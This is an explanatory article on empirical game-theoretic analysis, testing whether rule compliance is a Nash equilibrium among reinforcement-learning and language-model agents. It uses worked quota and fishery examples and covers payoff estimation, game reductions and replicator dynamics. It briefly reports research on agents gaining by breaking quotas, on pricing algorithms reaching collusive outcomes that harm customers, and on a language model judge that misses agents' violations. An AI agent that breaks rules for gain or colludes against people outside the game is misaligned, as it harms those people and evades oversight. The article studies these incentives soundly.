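# Empirical game-theoretic analysis of multi-agent reinforcement learning: testing whether compliance is a Nash equilibrium

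## What does it mean to ask whether compliance is a Nash equilibrium?

Empirical game-theoretic analysis is a method for studying strategic situations that are too complicated to write out as equations. An analyst simulates the situation many times, records each participant's reward under different combinations of behaviour, and applies game theory to the averages. When several software agents share an environment and a rule restrains all of them, the analyst can check whether any one agent would get more reward by breaking the rule while the others keep it. If no agent would, universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium.

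Sun, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a simple case of this kind. Five agents gather apples on a 20 by 20 grid. A tree dies if agents take more than five apples from it, and a new one appears somewhere else. A quota forbids any agent from collecting more than three apples at any time. When all five agents kept the quota, they gathered an average of 984.7 apples each. When one agent was free to take up to five at a time, it gathered 1,063.3, while the four that kept the quota averaged 976.0. The agent that broke the quota therefore gained 78.6 apples, or about 8 per cent. These figures are from runs without the boycott that Sun and colleagues also tested as a way to remove that gain.

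### From learning agents to a game

The agents in the apple game are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to collect more reward in future. The standard model of several such learners in one environment is a Markov game. It has a set of states (here, the positions of trees and agents) and a set of actions for each agent, such as moving and gathering. At each step, a transition rule determines the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, possibly with some randomness, and each agent receives a reward. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that a trained agent uses to choose actions based on its observations. An episode is one simulated play from start to end, which lasts 1,000 steps in the apple game.

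An agent's expected return is the reward it collects over an episode, averaged over all the chance events. For agent $i$ it is

$$V_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_{i,0}+\gamma\,r_{i,1}+\gamma^2\,r_{i,2}+\cdots\;\big|\;\pi\,\big]$$

where $r_{i,t}$ is the agent's reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$ the return is a plain total, and Sun and colleagues report their results that way, as apples per episode. The symbol to watch is $\pi$, which stands for the policies of all the agents together. Agent $i$'s return changes when somebody else's policy changes, and that is why this is a game and not just an optimisation problem.

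A normal-form game is a more compact description than a Markov game. It consists of a set of players and, for each player $i$, a set of strategies $S_i$ and a payoff function $u_i$. A profile assigns one strategy to every player, and $u_i$ gives player $i$'s payoff in each profile. We can convert a Markov game to normal form by treating each player's behavior over the whole episode as a single choice made beforehand. A strategy is then a policy, or a way of training one, and the payoff is the expected return. In the apple game, the two strategies are training an agent with the quota and training it without the quota.

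A deviation is a change of strategy by one player while the others keep theirs. Write $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone except $i$. A profile $s^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$u_i(s_i^*,s_{-i}^*)\;\ge\;u_i(s_i',s_{-i}^*)\qquad\text{for every player } i \text{ and every } s_i'\in S_i .$$

A Nash equilibrium is strict if any player who changes strategy alone does worse. It is weak if some player could switch strategies alone and get the same payoff. If compliance is only a weak equilibrium, an agent may have no incentive either to follow the rule or to break it.

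Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy $\sigma_i$ assigns a probability to each of player $i$'s strategies, and players then compare expected payoffs. Every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one Nash equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

Regret measures how far a profile falls short of equilibrium. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, define it by comparing what each player $i$ earns now with what each strategy $s'$ in $S_i$ would earn instead:

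$$\epsilon(\sigma)=\max_{i,\;s'}\;\big[\,u_i(s',\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\,\big].$$

Regret is the most that any player could gain by deviating, and at a Nash equilibrium it is zero. A profile whose regret is at most $\epsilon$ is an approximate equilibrium, or $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. In the apple game, with only the two strategies available, universal compliance has a regret of 78.6 apples. The term "approximate equilibrium" means little without the value of $\epsilon$, because $\epsilon$ is in the units of the payoffs and every profile qualifies if $\epsilon$ is large enough.

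### The deviation test by hand

In this invented example, two boats fish one lake under a quota, and each can comply or defect. The cells show each boat's catch in tons for a season, with the row boat's first.

| | Comply | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **Defect** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

When both boats comply, the row boat can raise its catch from 10 to 12 by defecting alone. One profitable deviation is enough to rule out an equilibrium, and the regret of this profile is 2. When both defect, either boat would drop from 6 to 4 by switching to complying, so mutual defection is a strict equilibrium. When only one complies, it can raise its catch from 4 to 6 by defecting too. A boat therefore catches more by defecting whatever the other does, which makes mutual defection the only equilibrium, even when mixed strategies are allowed. Both boats would catch more if both complied,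 so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now add a penalty. A boat that keeps the quota reports one that breaks it, and the offender forfeits 3 tons. When both defect, neither reports. The lone defector's 12 becomes 9 and the other payoffs stay as they were. Mutual compliance now passes the test strictly, because 9 is less than 10. But mutual defection passes as well: a boat that reforms alone still drops from 6 to 4. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each boat complies with probability 2/3. Against such an opponent, complying yields $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 10+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4=8$ and defecting yields $\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 9+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 6=8$, so neither boat can gain by changing. (With a forfeit of exactly 2 tons, mutual compliance would be a weak equilibrium.)

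### Which strategies count as compliant

A rule divides the strategies in a game into compliant and non-compliant ones, and a profile is compliant if every player's strategy is compliant. In *Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains*, Wellman, Kim and Duong (2013) used this division to study whether the nodes of a computer network would follow a security protocol if they were free not to. For mixed profiles, they define the level of compliance as the expected number of players who comply. In the mixed equilibrium of the two-boat game, that level is 4/3 out of 2. In the network, they found that compliance in equilibrium was substantial but not universal, and high enough to meet the protocol's security goals.

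Sun and colleagues classify policies the same way, calling a policy compliant if it follows all the rules and defective if it violates one or more. The defective set therefore includes both the agent that once took a fourth apple and the agent that takes five whenever it can, though these two may earn very different amounts.

A quota can be checked by counting, but other rules require a judge. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, had language-model agents share a simulated fishery under guidelines adapted from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code of conduct for fisheries, which require honest reporting among other things. A separate language model read each agent's recent actions and decided whether the agent had clearly violated the guidelines. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81 to 89 per cent of agents across the study's three environments,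 and the cheaper judge tended to miss violations rather than flag false ones. An equilibrium test that relied on such labels would count a mislabelled agent's earnings in the wrong cell of the payoff matrix.

### Four different claims about compliance

"Compliance is stable" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the next.

"Everyone complies" describes behaviour, and it can be true simply because somebody built the agents that way. All five apple gatherers kept the quota in the run with a payoff of 984.7, yet a lone defector would still have gained. *Kant-Q* (2026) gives another example, in which the learning algorithm of that name learns a single action for all the agents in a fishery. The lake holds 20 tons per agent, and whatever stock remains after the harvest doubles each month up to that limit. Each agent catches 120 tons over twelve months,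 and none exceeds the sustainable share of 10 tons a month. But if one agent could choose for itself and knew that the twelfth month was the last, it could take more than 10 tons that month, because the lake would be full and the loss of stock would no longer reduce its future catch. If total catch over the twelve months is all that counts, universal restraint in that lake is therefore not a Nash equilibrium.

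The claim that complying is an equilibrium is about each agent's incentive to change its strategy at one profile while the others keep theirs. It doesn't imply that agents would ever reach that profile. For example, two boats that both start by defecting have no individual reason to stop, with or without a penalty.

*Complying is the only equilibrium* is a much stronger claim, and often false. Finite Markov games always have at least one equilibrium but typically have several, as *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out, and these may differ substantially in the size and distribution of their payoffs. Sun and colleagues give the example of two cars that meet on a road and must each swerve left or right. They earn 1 each if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. If the rule is "swerve left", it is a strict equilibrium for both cars to comply, and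 also for both to violate the rule.

To test whether complying is best for the group, one compares payoffs across profiles without considering whether any player would gain by deviating. In the lake without a penalty, mutual compliance is best for the two boats but is not an equilibrium. An equilibrium can also be bad for some of the people it affects. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, let sellers choose among pretrained pricing algorithms and looked for equilibria in the simulated profits. With equal costs, each of the three types of algorithm they tried had at least one equilibrium with a collusive outcome. Such outcomes are good for the sellers but bad for their customers, who are not players in the game, so anyone claiming that complying is best for the group has to specify whom the group includes.

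Even for the apple quota, the results do not show that the rule raised the total harvest. Five compliant agents gathered 4,923.5 apples between them, while four compliant agents and one defector gathered 4,967.3. The difference is under 1 per cent and may be noise. Sun and colleagues defend the quota by appealing to long-term sustainability, which a single episode's apple count may not capture.

### The empirical game and the underlying game

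The deviation test needs payoffs. These were stipulated for the two boats, but nobody can derive them for the apple game. Each of the five agents has 33 possible actions, which makes about 39 million combinations at each of 1,000 steps, and neural networks choose the actions. The traditional approach is to use a stylised model that is simple enough to solve on paper. In their study of protocols, Wellman and colleagues grant that a well-made stylised model can give valid insights, but it always leaves open whether the result holds in a richer environment. They instead simulate the richer environment and use the average earnings of each strategy in each profile as the payoffs of a game.

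The approach dates from around 2000. The earliest published example that Wellman and colleagues found for their survey is in William Walsh's 2001 doctoral dissertation, which estimated payoffs for bidding strategies in a supply chain. In 2002, Walsh and his colleagues at IBM analysed pricing and bidding games with up to twenty agents and three ready-made strategies. According to the survey, their paper was the first to argue explicitly for equilibrium analysis of games estimated by simulation. The name "empirical game-theoretic analysis" goes back to Wellman (2006), *Methods for Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*. "Empirical" distinguished the approach from the game theory of the time, which was mostly deductive.

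Such a study produces an empirical game, a game model with a limited set of strategies whose payoffs come from simulation. The underlying game is the full strategic situation that the simulator represents, with every strategy it allows. The survey describes three ways the empirical game differs from the underlying game.

The simulator is itself a model. A grid of apple trees leaves out nearly everything about a real fishery or forest, so an equilibrium on the grid is informative about a real one only to the extent that the grid resembles it in the ways that affect incentives.

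The empirical game also leaves out strategies, so a finding against compliance carries over to the underlying game more readily than a finding in its favour. In the apple game, two ways of training stand in for every policy the simulator allows. Regret is the maximum gain from the available deviations, so adding strategies can raise a profile's regret but never lower it. If a lone defector gains in the empirical game, and the payoffs are accurate, then compliance is not an equilibrium of the underlying game either. But even if no included defector gains, an omitted one might, such as an agent that breaks the quota only near the end of the episode.

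Finally, the payoffs are noisy. Each figure in the apple game is an average over 100 episodes, and another 100 would give a somewhat different average. In the lake game with the penalty, complying beats defecting by only one ton, so an error of 1.5 tons in one cell could reverse the conclusion. The quota-breaker gains 78.6 apples, or about 8 per cent, which is a slightly narrower margin in proportion. Whether that margin is large enough to trust depends on how much returns vary between episodes and between training runs, which cannot be determined from the averages alone.

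## How is a payoff matrix built from learning agents?

To fill one cell of a payoff matrix, an analyst picks a profile, has the agents play it in the simulator many times, and records each player's average return. Hand-written strategies require little beyond this. The survey by Wellman and colleagues gives an example in which three bidders compete in three sequential auctions. A strategy is a fraction (0.3, 0.5 or 0.7), and a bidder always offers that fraction of the value the next item would add to its winnings so far. Over 10,000 simulated runs, a bidder earned 51.5 on average when all three used 0.3. A bidder that switched alone earned 44.2 with 0.5 and 28.9 with 0.7, so everyone using 0.3 is a Nash equilibrium of that empirical game.

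Reinforcement learning adds a training step to the procedure. Analysts choose the strategies and profiles, train the agents, simulate each profile, average the payoffs, and enter the averages in the matrix. They differ over when to train the agents. In cross-play, they train a set of policies once, freeze them, and combine them in different ways to fill every cell. In training per cell, they train a new group of agents for every profile. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about whether compliance is an equilibrium.

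### Cross-play with frozen policies

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used cross-play to find out what kind of game two learning agents face. In one of their environments, Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and every apple grows back after a set delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a set number of steps. Removing the other agent gives no direct reward but leaves all the apples to the shooter. Leibo and colleagues could make apples scarce or plentiful by changing the regrowth delay, and could make removals short or long.

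Leibo and colleagues trained agents for 40 million steps in each version of Gathering, with both agents learning at once. Agents fired more often when they had trained with scarcer apples or longer removals. The researchers then classed policies from versions with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies from versions with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. To build the matrix for a given version, they drew two policies from these sets, played them against each other for an episode, and recorded the returns in the matching cell. They repeated this until the average returns settled.

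The matrix has four distinct payoffs. $R$ is what each agent gets if both cooperate and $P$ what each gets if both defect. When only one defects, it gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. Leibo and colleagues call the game a social dilemma if

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad 2R>T+S,\qquad\text{and}\quad T>R\ \text{ or }\ P>S.$$

The last two inequalities, called greed and fear, show whether an agent gains by deviating alone. If $T>R$, an agent gains by defecting while the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. If $P>S$, an agent loses by cooperating while the other defects, so mutual defection is a strict equilibrium. Both inequalities hold in a prisoner's dilemma. Greed without fear gives Chicken, and fear without greed gives a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation is also an equilibrium (strict if $R>T$).

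Most versions of Gathering that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two defectors tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a cooperator facing a defector gets none. In the other environment, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one of them catches it. Leibo and colleagues found all three kinds of dilemma in Wolfpack, depending on the size of the group bonus and how near the second wolf had to be. Whether mutual cooperation was a Nash equilibrium therefore depended on the environment's settings.

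Three features of this design matter when adapting it to test compliance. First, agents fire beams to varying degrees, so defining a cooperator requires a threshold, and moderately aggressive policies may belong to neither set. Compliance with an explicit rule is easier to classify, since a policy either breaks the rule or doesn't. Second, the policies were trained in different versions of the environment than the one under test. An agent that learned to defect when apples were scarce may defect poorly when they are plentiful, in which case the matrix understates $T$. Third, each cell averages over many policies, which can hide a profitable defection. Suppose a complier earns 10 against another complier, while nine out of ten defectors would earn 8 and the tenth would earn 15. The average defector earns 8.7, so compliance passes the test even though one sampled policy gains 5 by defecting.

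The matrix also doesn't show how hard each policy is to learn. Larger neural networks made agents more likely to defect in Gathering, where the difficult skill is aiming the beam, and less likely to in Wolfpack, where it is hunting together. Leibo and colleagues point out that two prisoner's dilemmas with similar payoffs can therefore lead to quite different behaviour.

*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) applied the same procedure to four agents that control the valves of a shared water supply. It varied how fast the supply refilled to get policies with different levels of restraint.

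### Training every profile afresh

When agents are trained separately for each cell of the payoff matrix, those in a mixed profile learn together from the start, some under the rule and some free of it. In the apple-quota game of Sun and colleagues, the two strategies are learning under the rule and learning without it.

This changes what it means for the other players to keep their strategies while one player deviates. If a strategy is a frozen policy, the others still respond to the same observations in the same way. If a strategy is a way of training, they keep only their training rule, and their policies can change because they trained with a defector.

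In an invented example, two boats share a lake where a rule forbids fishing at night. If both comply, each lands 10 tons in a season, and if both fish at night, each lands 6. Boats that trained together under the rule have learned to fish in the morning, so the stock partly recovers by nightfall. When the analyst freezes the policy of one of these boats and pairs it with a night fisher, the night fisher lands 13 tons and the frozen boat lands 5.

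Now the analyst trains a compliant boat and a night fisher together from scratch. The compliant boat learns to fish just before sunset, which is legal and leaves fewer fish for the night. The compliant boat lands 8 tons, and the night fisher lands only 9.

| Row boat, column boat | Cross-play | Training per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Comply, comply | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Comply, defect | 5, 13 | 8, 9 |
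| Defect, comply | 13, 5 | 9, 8 |
| Defect, defect | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |

In the cross-play matrix, a lone defector gains 3 tons, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the other matrix, a lone defector loses 1 ton, and a boat that faces a defector also does better by complying (8 tons rather than 6), so mutual compliance is the only equilibrium.

Both matrices are valid, but they apply to different situations. The cross-play matrix applies when one boat changes its behaviour while the other carries on as before. The matrix from training per cell applies when two owners each decide, before any training starts, whether to train their boat under the rule. The second matrix therefore does not show that a boat already on the lake has nothing to gain from night fishing. Such a boat would land 3 extra tons every season until the other had relearned. If relearning took 20 seasons, and the defector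 began losing 1 ton a season only then, it would stay ahead overall for almost another 60 seasons.

Retraining can also help the defector. A defector that trains alongside compliers can learn when they leave the lake, which one trained only among other defectors may never have been able to do. Leibo and colleagues also expect some policies to be hard to learn next to certain partners, such as effective cooperation with a partner that keeps defecting. A low payoff in a mixed cell may therefore reflect poor training rather than a weak incentive. If the defector learned badly, compliance would pass the test for the wrong reason.

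### How many profiles there are

If ten boats each choose between two strategies, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ profiles. But if the boats are interchangeable, only the number of defectors matters. That number runs from 0 to 10, so there are 11 distinct profiles.

Game theorists call a game symmetric if all players have the same strategies and the same payoff function, and a player's payoff depends only on its own strategy and on how many others choose each strategy. With $n$ players and $k$ strategies, a symmetric game has

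$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

distinct profiles. To see why, write a profile as $n$ stars, one per player, with $k-1$ bars between them to separate the strategies. Choosing which $n$ of the $n+k-1$ positions hold stars determines the profile. For the three bidders with three strategies, the formula gives 10 profiles where there would otherwise be 27.

The count still grows quickly. Ten players with ten strategies have 92,378 distinct profiles, and fifteen players with fifteen strategies have more than 77 million. For learning agents, the amount of computation also depends heavily on how the matrix is built. Training separately for each cell in the ten-boat example means training 11 groups of ten agents, and repeating this for every additional training seed. Cross-play requires only enough training to produce some compliant policies and some defective ones, after which each further cell requires only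 simulation.

The analyst can assume symmetry only if the players are interchangeable in the simulator. If one boat always starts next to the best fishing ground, treating it as interchangeable with the rest mixes its advantage into the average payoff for whichever strategy it uses. Where players differ in a known way, the analyst can sort them into roles and treat them as interchangeable within each role. For example, five large boats and five small ones, with two strategies each, have $6\times 6=36$ distinct profiles.

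Someone who wants to know only whether universal compliance is an equilibrium doesn't need to fill in the whole matrix. As Wellman and colleagues note, a profile's regret depends only on the payoffs in that profile and in those reached when one player changes strategy. For ten interchangeable boats and two strategies, those are two cells: ten compliers, and nine compliers with one defector. The other nine cells are needed to find out whether there are other equilibria, and how many boats have to comply before complying gives a boat a higher payoff than defecting.

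### Heuristic payoff tables and Schelling diagrams

A heuristic payoff table is a compact way to store a symmetric game. Each row lists a profile, which is the number of players using each strategy, and the payoff to each strategy. Walsh and his colleagues at IBM introduced the format in their 2002 paper. Here is a table for an invented lake with ten fishing boats. Fish are more plentiful when more boats comply, and compliant boats report defectors, which lowers defectors' payoffs once enough boats comply.

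| Compliers | Defectors | Payoff to a complier | Payoff to a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| 7 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | – |

A boat that switches strategy changes the number of compliers and defectors, which moves it to a different row of the payoff matrix. The deviation test therefore compares the boat's current payoff with its payoff in the new row, not with the other payoff in the same row. With seven compliers and three defectors, every boat earns 9. If a complier defects, there are six compliers and four defectors, and it earns 11. If a defector complies instead, there are eight compliers, and it earns 10. Both kinds of boat can gain by switching, so the profile is not an equilibrium even though all the boats earn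 the same.

A Schelling diagram avoids this trap. It plots the payoff of each choice against the number of *other* players who comply, so the two values above any point on the horizontal axis are the two options open to the same boat. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied choices of this kind in a 1973 article. For the ten boats, the two curves run through these points:

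| Others who comply | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to complying | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Payoff to defecting | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

A boat earns more by defecting when six or fewer others comply, and more by complying when seven or more do. If all nine others comply, it earns 12 by complying and 7 by defecting. If all nine defect, it earns 6 by defecting and 3 by complying. Universal compliance and universal defection are therefore both strict equilibria, and no other profile in the table is an equilibrium.

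The two-player matrix of $R$, $P$, $S$ and $T$ doesn't extend directly to larger groups, so *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) used Schelling diagrams instead. More recently, *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) used them to check that the environments in its test suite are social dilemmas. A diagram with two curves can show only two strategies, so a study that distinguishes small violations from large ones needs the full payoff table.

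### Shrinking the number of players

When there are too many profiles to simulate, an analyst can estimate some cells from neighbouring ones. Wellman and colleagues tried this in the auction by adding a fourth fraction, 0.4. For a bidder using 0.4 against two using 0.3, averaging the entries for 0.3 and 0.5 gave a payoff of 47.85, whereas simulation gave 50.48. The error of 2.6 is larger than the actual margin of about 1 by which 0.3 beats 0.4 against those opponents, so interpolation is a poor way to test a deviation when the payoffs are close.

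Player reduction takes another approach and replaces a game of $n$ players with a game of $p$ players, where $p$ is much smaller. The payoffs still come from simulations of the full game, but only some of its profiles are needed. Wellman, Reeves and colleagues, in *Approximate Strategic Reasoning through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games*, proposed hierarchical reduction, in which each player of the small game stands for a block of $n/p$ players who all use the same strategy. Write $u(s;\dots)$ for the payoff to strategy $s$ in the full game given everyone else's strategies, and $m\cdot t$ for $m$ players who use strategy $t$. If the other players in the small game use $t_1,\dots,t_{p-1}$, hierarchical reduction sets

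$$u^{(p)}(s;\,t_1,\dots,t_{p-1})=u\Big(s;\ \big(\tfrac{n}{p}-1\big)\cdot s,\ \tfrac{n}{p}\cdot t_1,\ \dots,\ \tfrac{n}{p}\cdot t_{p-1}\Big).$$

With $p=2$, the reduction groups the ten boats into two blocks of five. If both blocks comply, each boat earns 12. If one complies and the other defects, the compliers earn 7 and the defectors 11. If both defect, each boat earns 6. Complying is better whatever the other block does (12 against 11, and 7 against 6), so universal compliance appears to be the only equilibrium. But universal defection is also an equilibrium of the full game. From there, a single boat that switches to compliance drops from 6 to 3, whereas five boats that switch together rise from 6 to 7. The reduction misses this equilibrium because the $(n/p-1)\cdot s$ term in the formula makes the rest of the block switch with the deviating player.

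The same feature can hide a profitable violation. One boat might gain by exceeding its quota, even though five boats doing so together would ruin the stock and lose. Hierarchical reduction would test only the five boats exceeding it together, so universal compliance would wrongly appear to be a Nash equilibrium.

The twins reduction also uses two players, but each controls one boat and treats the other player as representing the remaining nine. A defector who faces a complier therefore gets the payoff of one defector among nine compliers, which is 7. A complier who faces a defector gets the payoff of one complier among nine defectors, which is 3. Universal compliance and universal defection are again both equilibria. In general, everyone playing $s$ is an equilibrium of the twins game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game.

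However, the twins reduction ignores everything between the two extremes. The ten-boat game also has a mixed equilibrium in which every boat complies with the same probability, about 0.73, and the twins matrix puts that probability at 0.375. Wiedenbeck and Wellman, in *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction*, generalised the idea to more than two players. Each player still controls one boat, and each of the others stands for an equal share of the rest:

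$$u^{(p)}(s;\,t_1,\dots,t_{p-1})=u\Big(s;\ \tfrac{n-1}{p-1}\cdot t_1,\ \dots,\ \tfrac{n-1}{p-1}\cdot t_{p-1}\Big).$$

With $p=4$, each of the other three players stands for three boats, so the small game uses the payoffs for 0, 3, 6 and 9 other compliers. The mixed equilibrium is then about 0.68, much closer to the true value. The reduction saves little in a game this small, because it still needs eight of the 11 profiles. But with 100 agents and five strategies, a four-player reduction needs only 175 of about 4.6 million profiles.

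Any of these reductions can be arbitrarily inaccurate in the worst case, but deviation-preserving reduction has worked fairly well in practice. Wellman and colleagues cite 2018 work by Brinkman, who reduced financial markets of up to 216 agents to four or six players and found that the added regret was small relative to the variability of the models. Checking a reduced game's equilibrium in the full game is also often feasible, because it requires evaluating only the equilibrium's own profiles and the deviations from them.

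### A matrix filled by language models

A strategy can also be a single tactic in a conversation, rather than a policy or a way of training one. In *Game of Phones*, Basta, Carpentier and colleagues (2026) simulated calls between a scammer who wants payment-card details and a "baiter" who poses as a victim to waste the scammer's time. A language model played both sides, with 100 calls each for GPT-4, Mixtral and DeepSeek and a limit of 50 turns per call. The game's strategies are ten tactics for each side, such as urgency or reassurance for the scammer and delay or counter-questioning for the baiter, and the model picked one on every turn.

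Basta and colleagues filled the cell for each pair of tactics by averaging the scammer's utility over every turn in which that pair occurred, across all of a model's calls. They calculated utility with a formula that rises with the share of the card details the scammer has obtained so far and with other personal information, and falls as the call gets longer. The scammer also gets a bonus for a complete set of details and a smaller one for hanging up early. The baiter's payoff is the negative of the scammer's.

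Each model has its own ten-by-ten matrix, whose equilibrium is a mix of tactics. For DeepSeek as baiter, the equilibrium puts 72.0 per cent on counter-questioning, and the model used that tactic on 70.0 per cent of turns. GPT-4 fabricated information on 13.6 per cent of turns, compared with 54.2 per cent in its equilibrium. Basta and colleagues conclude that models closer to equilibrium bait better, but their figures for three models don't consistently support this. GPT-4 was further from its equilibrium than Mixtral was on both of their distance measures, yet the scammer won fewer of GPT-4's calls (49 per cent, compared with 88 per cent of Mixtral's).

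The models in this construction weren't retrained, but each saw a record of its 20 most recent games and could change its choices accordingly, so the method is neither cross-play between frozen policies nor training per cell. More importantly, the models chose their own tactics in response to how the call was going, so two cells may differ in much more than the tactics. The scammer's utility on a turn depends on everything the baiter has already given away. If a baiter tends to delay only after it has revealed most of the card details, delay will have a bad average because of those earlier disclosures.

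Letting the models choose their tactics also leaves some cells nearly empty. DeepSeek's baiter tried to extract information from the scammer on about 0.1 per cent of some 4,200 turns, or roughly four turns across ten cells. Its scammer never used emotional manipulation, so the average is undefined for every pair that includes that tactic. Basta and colleagues acknowledge that their matrix pools turns from all stages of a call, and they leave modelling the order of moves to future work.

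These calls involved no rule to comply with, but labelling single turns would be risky in a test of compliance. Suppose a boat breaks the rules on the first day to drive the others off the best fishing ground, then fishes there legally for the rest of the season. An analyst who labels each day separately would credit nearly all of the boat's profit to compliance, while one who labels whole policies would count all of it as a defector's payoff.

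## How are equilibria found in an empirical game?

The most direct method is to compare what each player earns in a profile with what that player would earn by switching alone to each other strategy. In the auction that Wellman and colleagues simulated, a strategy is the fraction of an item's added value that a bidder offers. When all three bidders use 0.3, each earns 51.5. A bidder who switches alone earns 44.2 with 0.5 and 28.9 with 0.7, so nobody gains by switching. Because the bidders are interchangeable, this check needs only three of the game's ten profiles.

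Finding every equilibrium takes all ten. Each row below fixes what the other two bidders do and lists what the third earns with each fraction, so a bidder who deviates moves along a row:

| Other two bidders | Bids 0.3 | Bids 0.5 | Bids 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| One at 0.3, one at 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| One at 0.3, one at 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| Both at 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
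| One at 0.5, one at 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| Both at 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

Every profile except the one with everyone at 0.3 has a profitable deviation. In most of them, the gain from deviating is large. With one bidder at 0.3 and two at 0.7, for example, a bidder at 0.7 gains 14.2 by moving to 0.3. But with everyone at 0.5, each bidder earns 36.8 and would earn 36.9 by switching alone to 0.3. Sampling error could easily account for a gain that small. An analyst who accepted any profile with a regret below 0.5 would report two approximate equilibria, and each bidder earns 14.7 less in one than in the other.

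An analyst can sometimes shorten the work by discarding dominated strategies, those that earn less than some alternative whatever the other players do. A bidder at 0.7 always earns less than it would at 0.5. With 0.7 gone, a bidder at 0.5 always earns less than it would at 0.3, though in one case by only 0.1. Only 0.3 remains, so the only equilibrium is for every bidder to play 0.3, even if bidders can randomise.

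As a game grows, checking whether one profile is an equilibrium still takes relatively few simulations, but searching for an equilibrium takes many. In the game with 15 interchangeable players and 15 strategies, an analyst can test whether universal use of one strategy is an equilibrium by simulating 15 profiles. If the players are not interchangeable, the test takes 211 profiles (the original and 14 deviations for each player).

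### Mixtures of compliance and defection

Players can also randomise in equilibrium. Every strategy that a player uses with positive probability must then earn the same expected payoff, and no unused strategy may earn more. Otherwise the player would gain by shifting probability towards the better strategy. In the ten-boat lake from the previous section, complying and not complying earn the same expected payoff when each boat complies with probability of about 0.73.

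The 73 per cent can mean that each owner draws a policy at random before every season and gets the compliant one 73 per cent of the time. It can also mean that 73 per cent of a large pool of boats are compliant, and ten are drawn at random from the pool for each season. A boat that keeps the rule on 73 per cent of its fishing days is a different case. It breaks the rule in practically every season, so its policy counts as defective and needs its own row in the payoff table.

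A mixture with a high rate of compliance can also produce violations nearly all the time. If each of ten boats complies with probability 0.73, an average of 7.3 comply, but all ten comply in only about 4 per cent of seasons. That may be good enough for a fishing quota, but not for a rule that fails if it is broken once, such as a ban on leaking a password.

Mixtures take more simulations to check than pure profiles, because the analyst has to simulate every profile the mixture can produce. If ten interchangeable boats mix complying and defecting, the analyst has to simulate all 11 profiles, plus ten more for each further strategy a boat might switch to.

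### Replicator dynamics as a solver

Analysts usually find mixed equilibria numerically. A common method for symmetric games is replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology: strategies that earn more than average become more common, and the rest become rarer. Write $\sigma_t(s)$ for the probability of strategy $s$ at step $t$. The update is

$$\sigma_{t+1}(s)=\sigma_t(s)\,\Big[\,1+\eta\,\big(u(s,\sigma_t)-\bar u(\sigma_t)\big)\Big]$$

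where $u(s,\sigma_t)$ is the expected payoff to $s$ when all the other players use the current mixture, $\bar u(\sigma_t)$ is the average payoff across the mixture, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The analyst repeats the update until the probabilities stop changing or a step limit runs out.

Take an invented game for two players, with these payoffs to the row player:

| | Other complies | Other defects |
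|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 4 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 2 |

If the other player complies with probability $p$, complying earns $4p$ and defecting earns $3p+2(1-p)=2+p$. Complying is better when $4p>2+p$, which means $p>2/3$.

Suppose the solver starts at $p=0.8$ with $\eta=0.1$. Complying earns 3.2, defecting earns 2.8, and the average is 3.12, so the new probability of complying is $0.8\times(1+0.1\times0.08)=0.8064$. Further steps move this probability towards 1. If the solver starts at $p=0.6$ instead, complying earns 2.4 against an average of 2.48, so the probability falls to 0.5952 and keeps falling towards 0.

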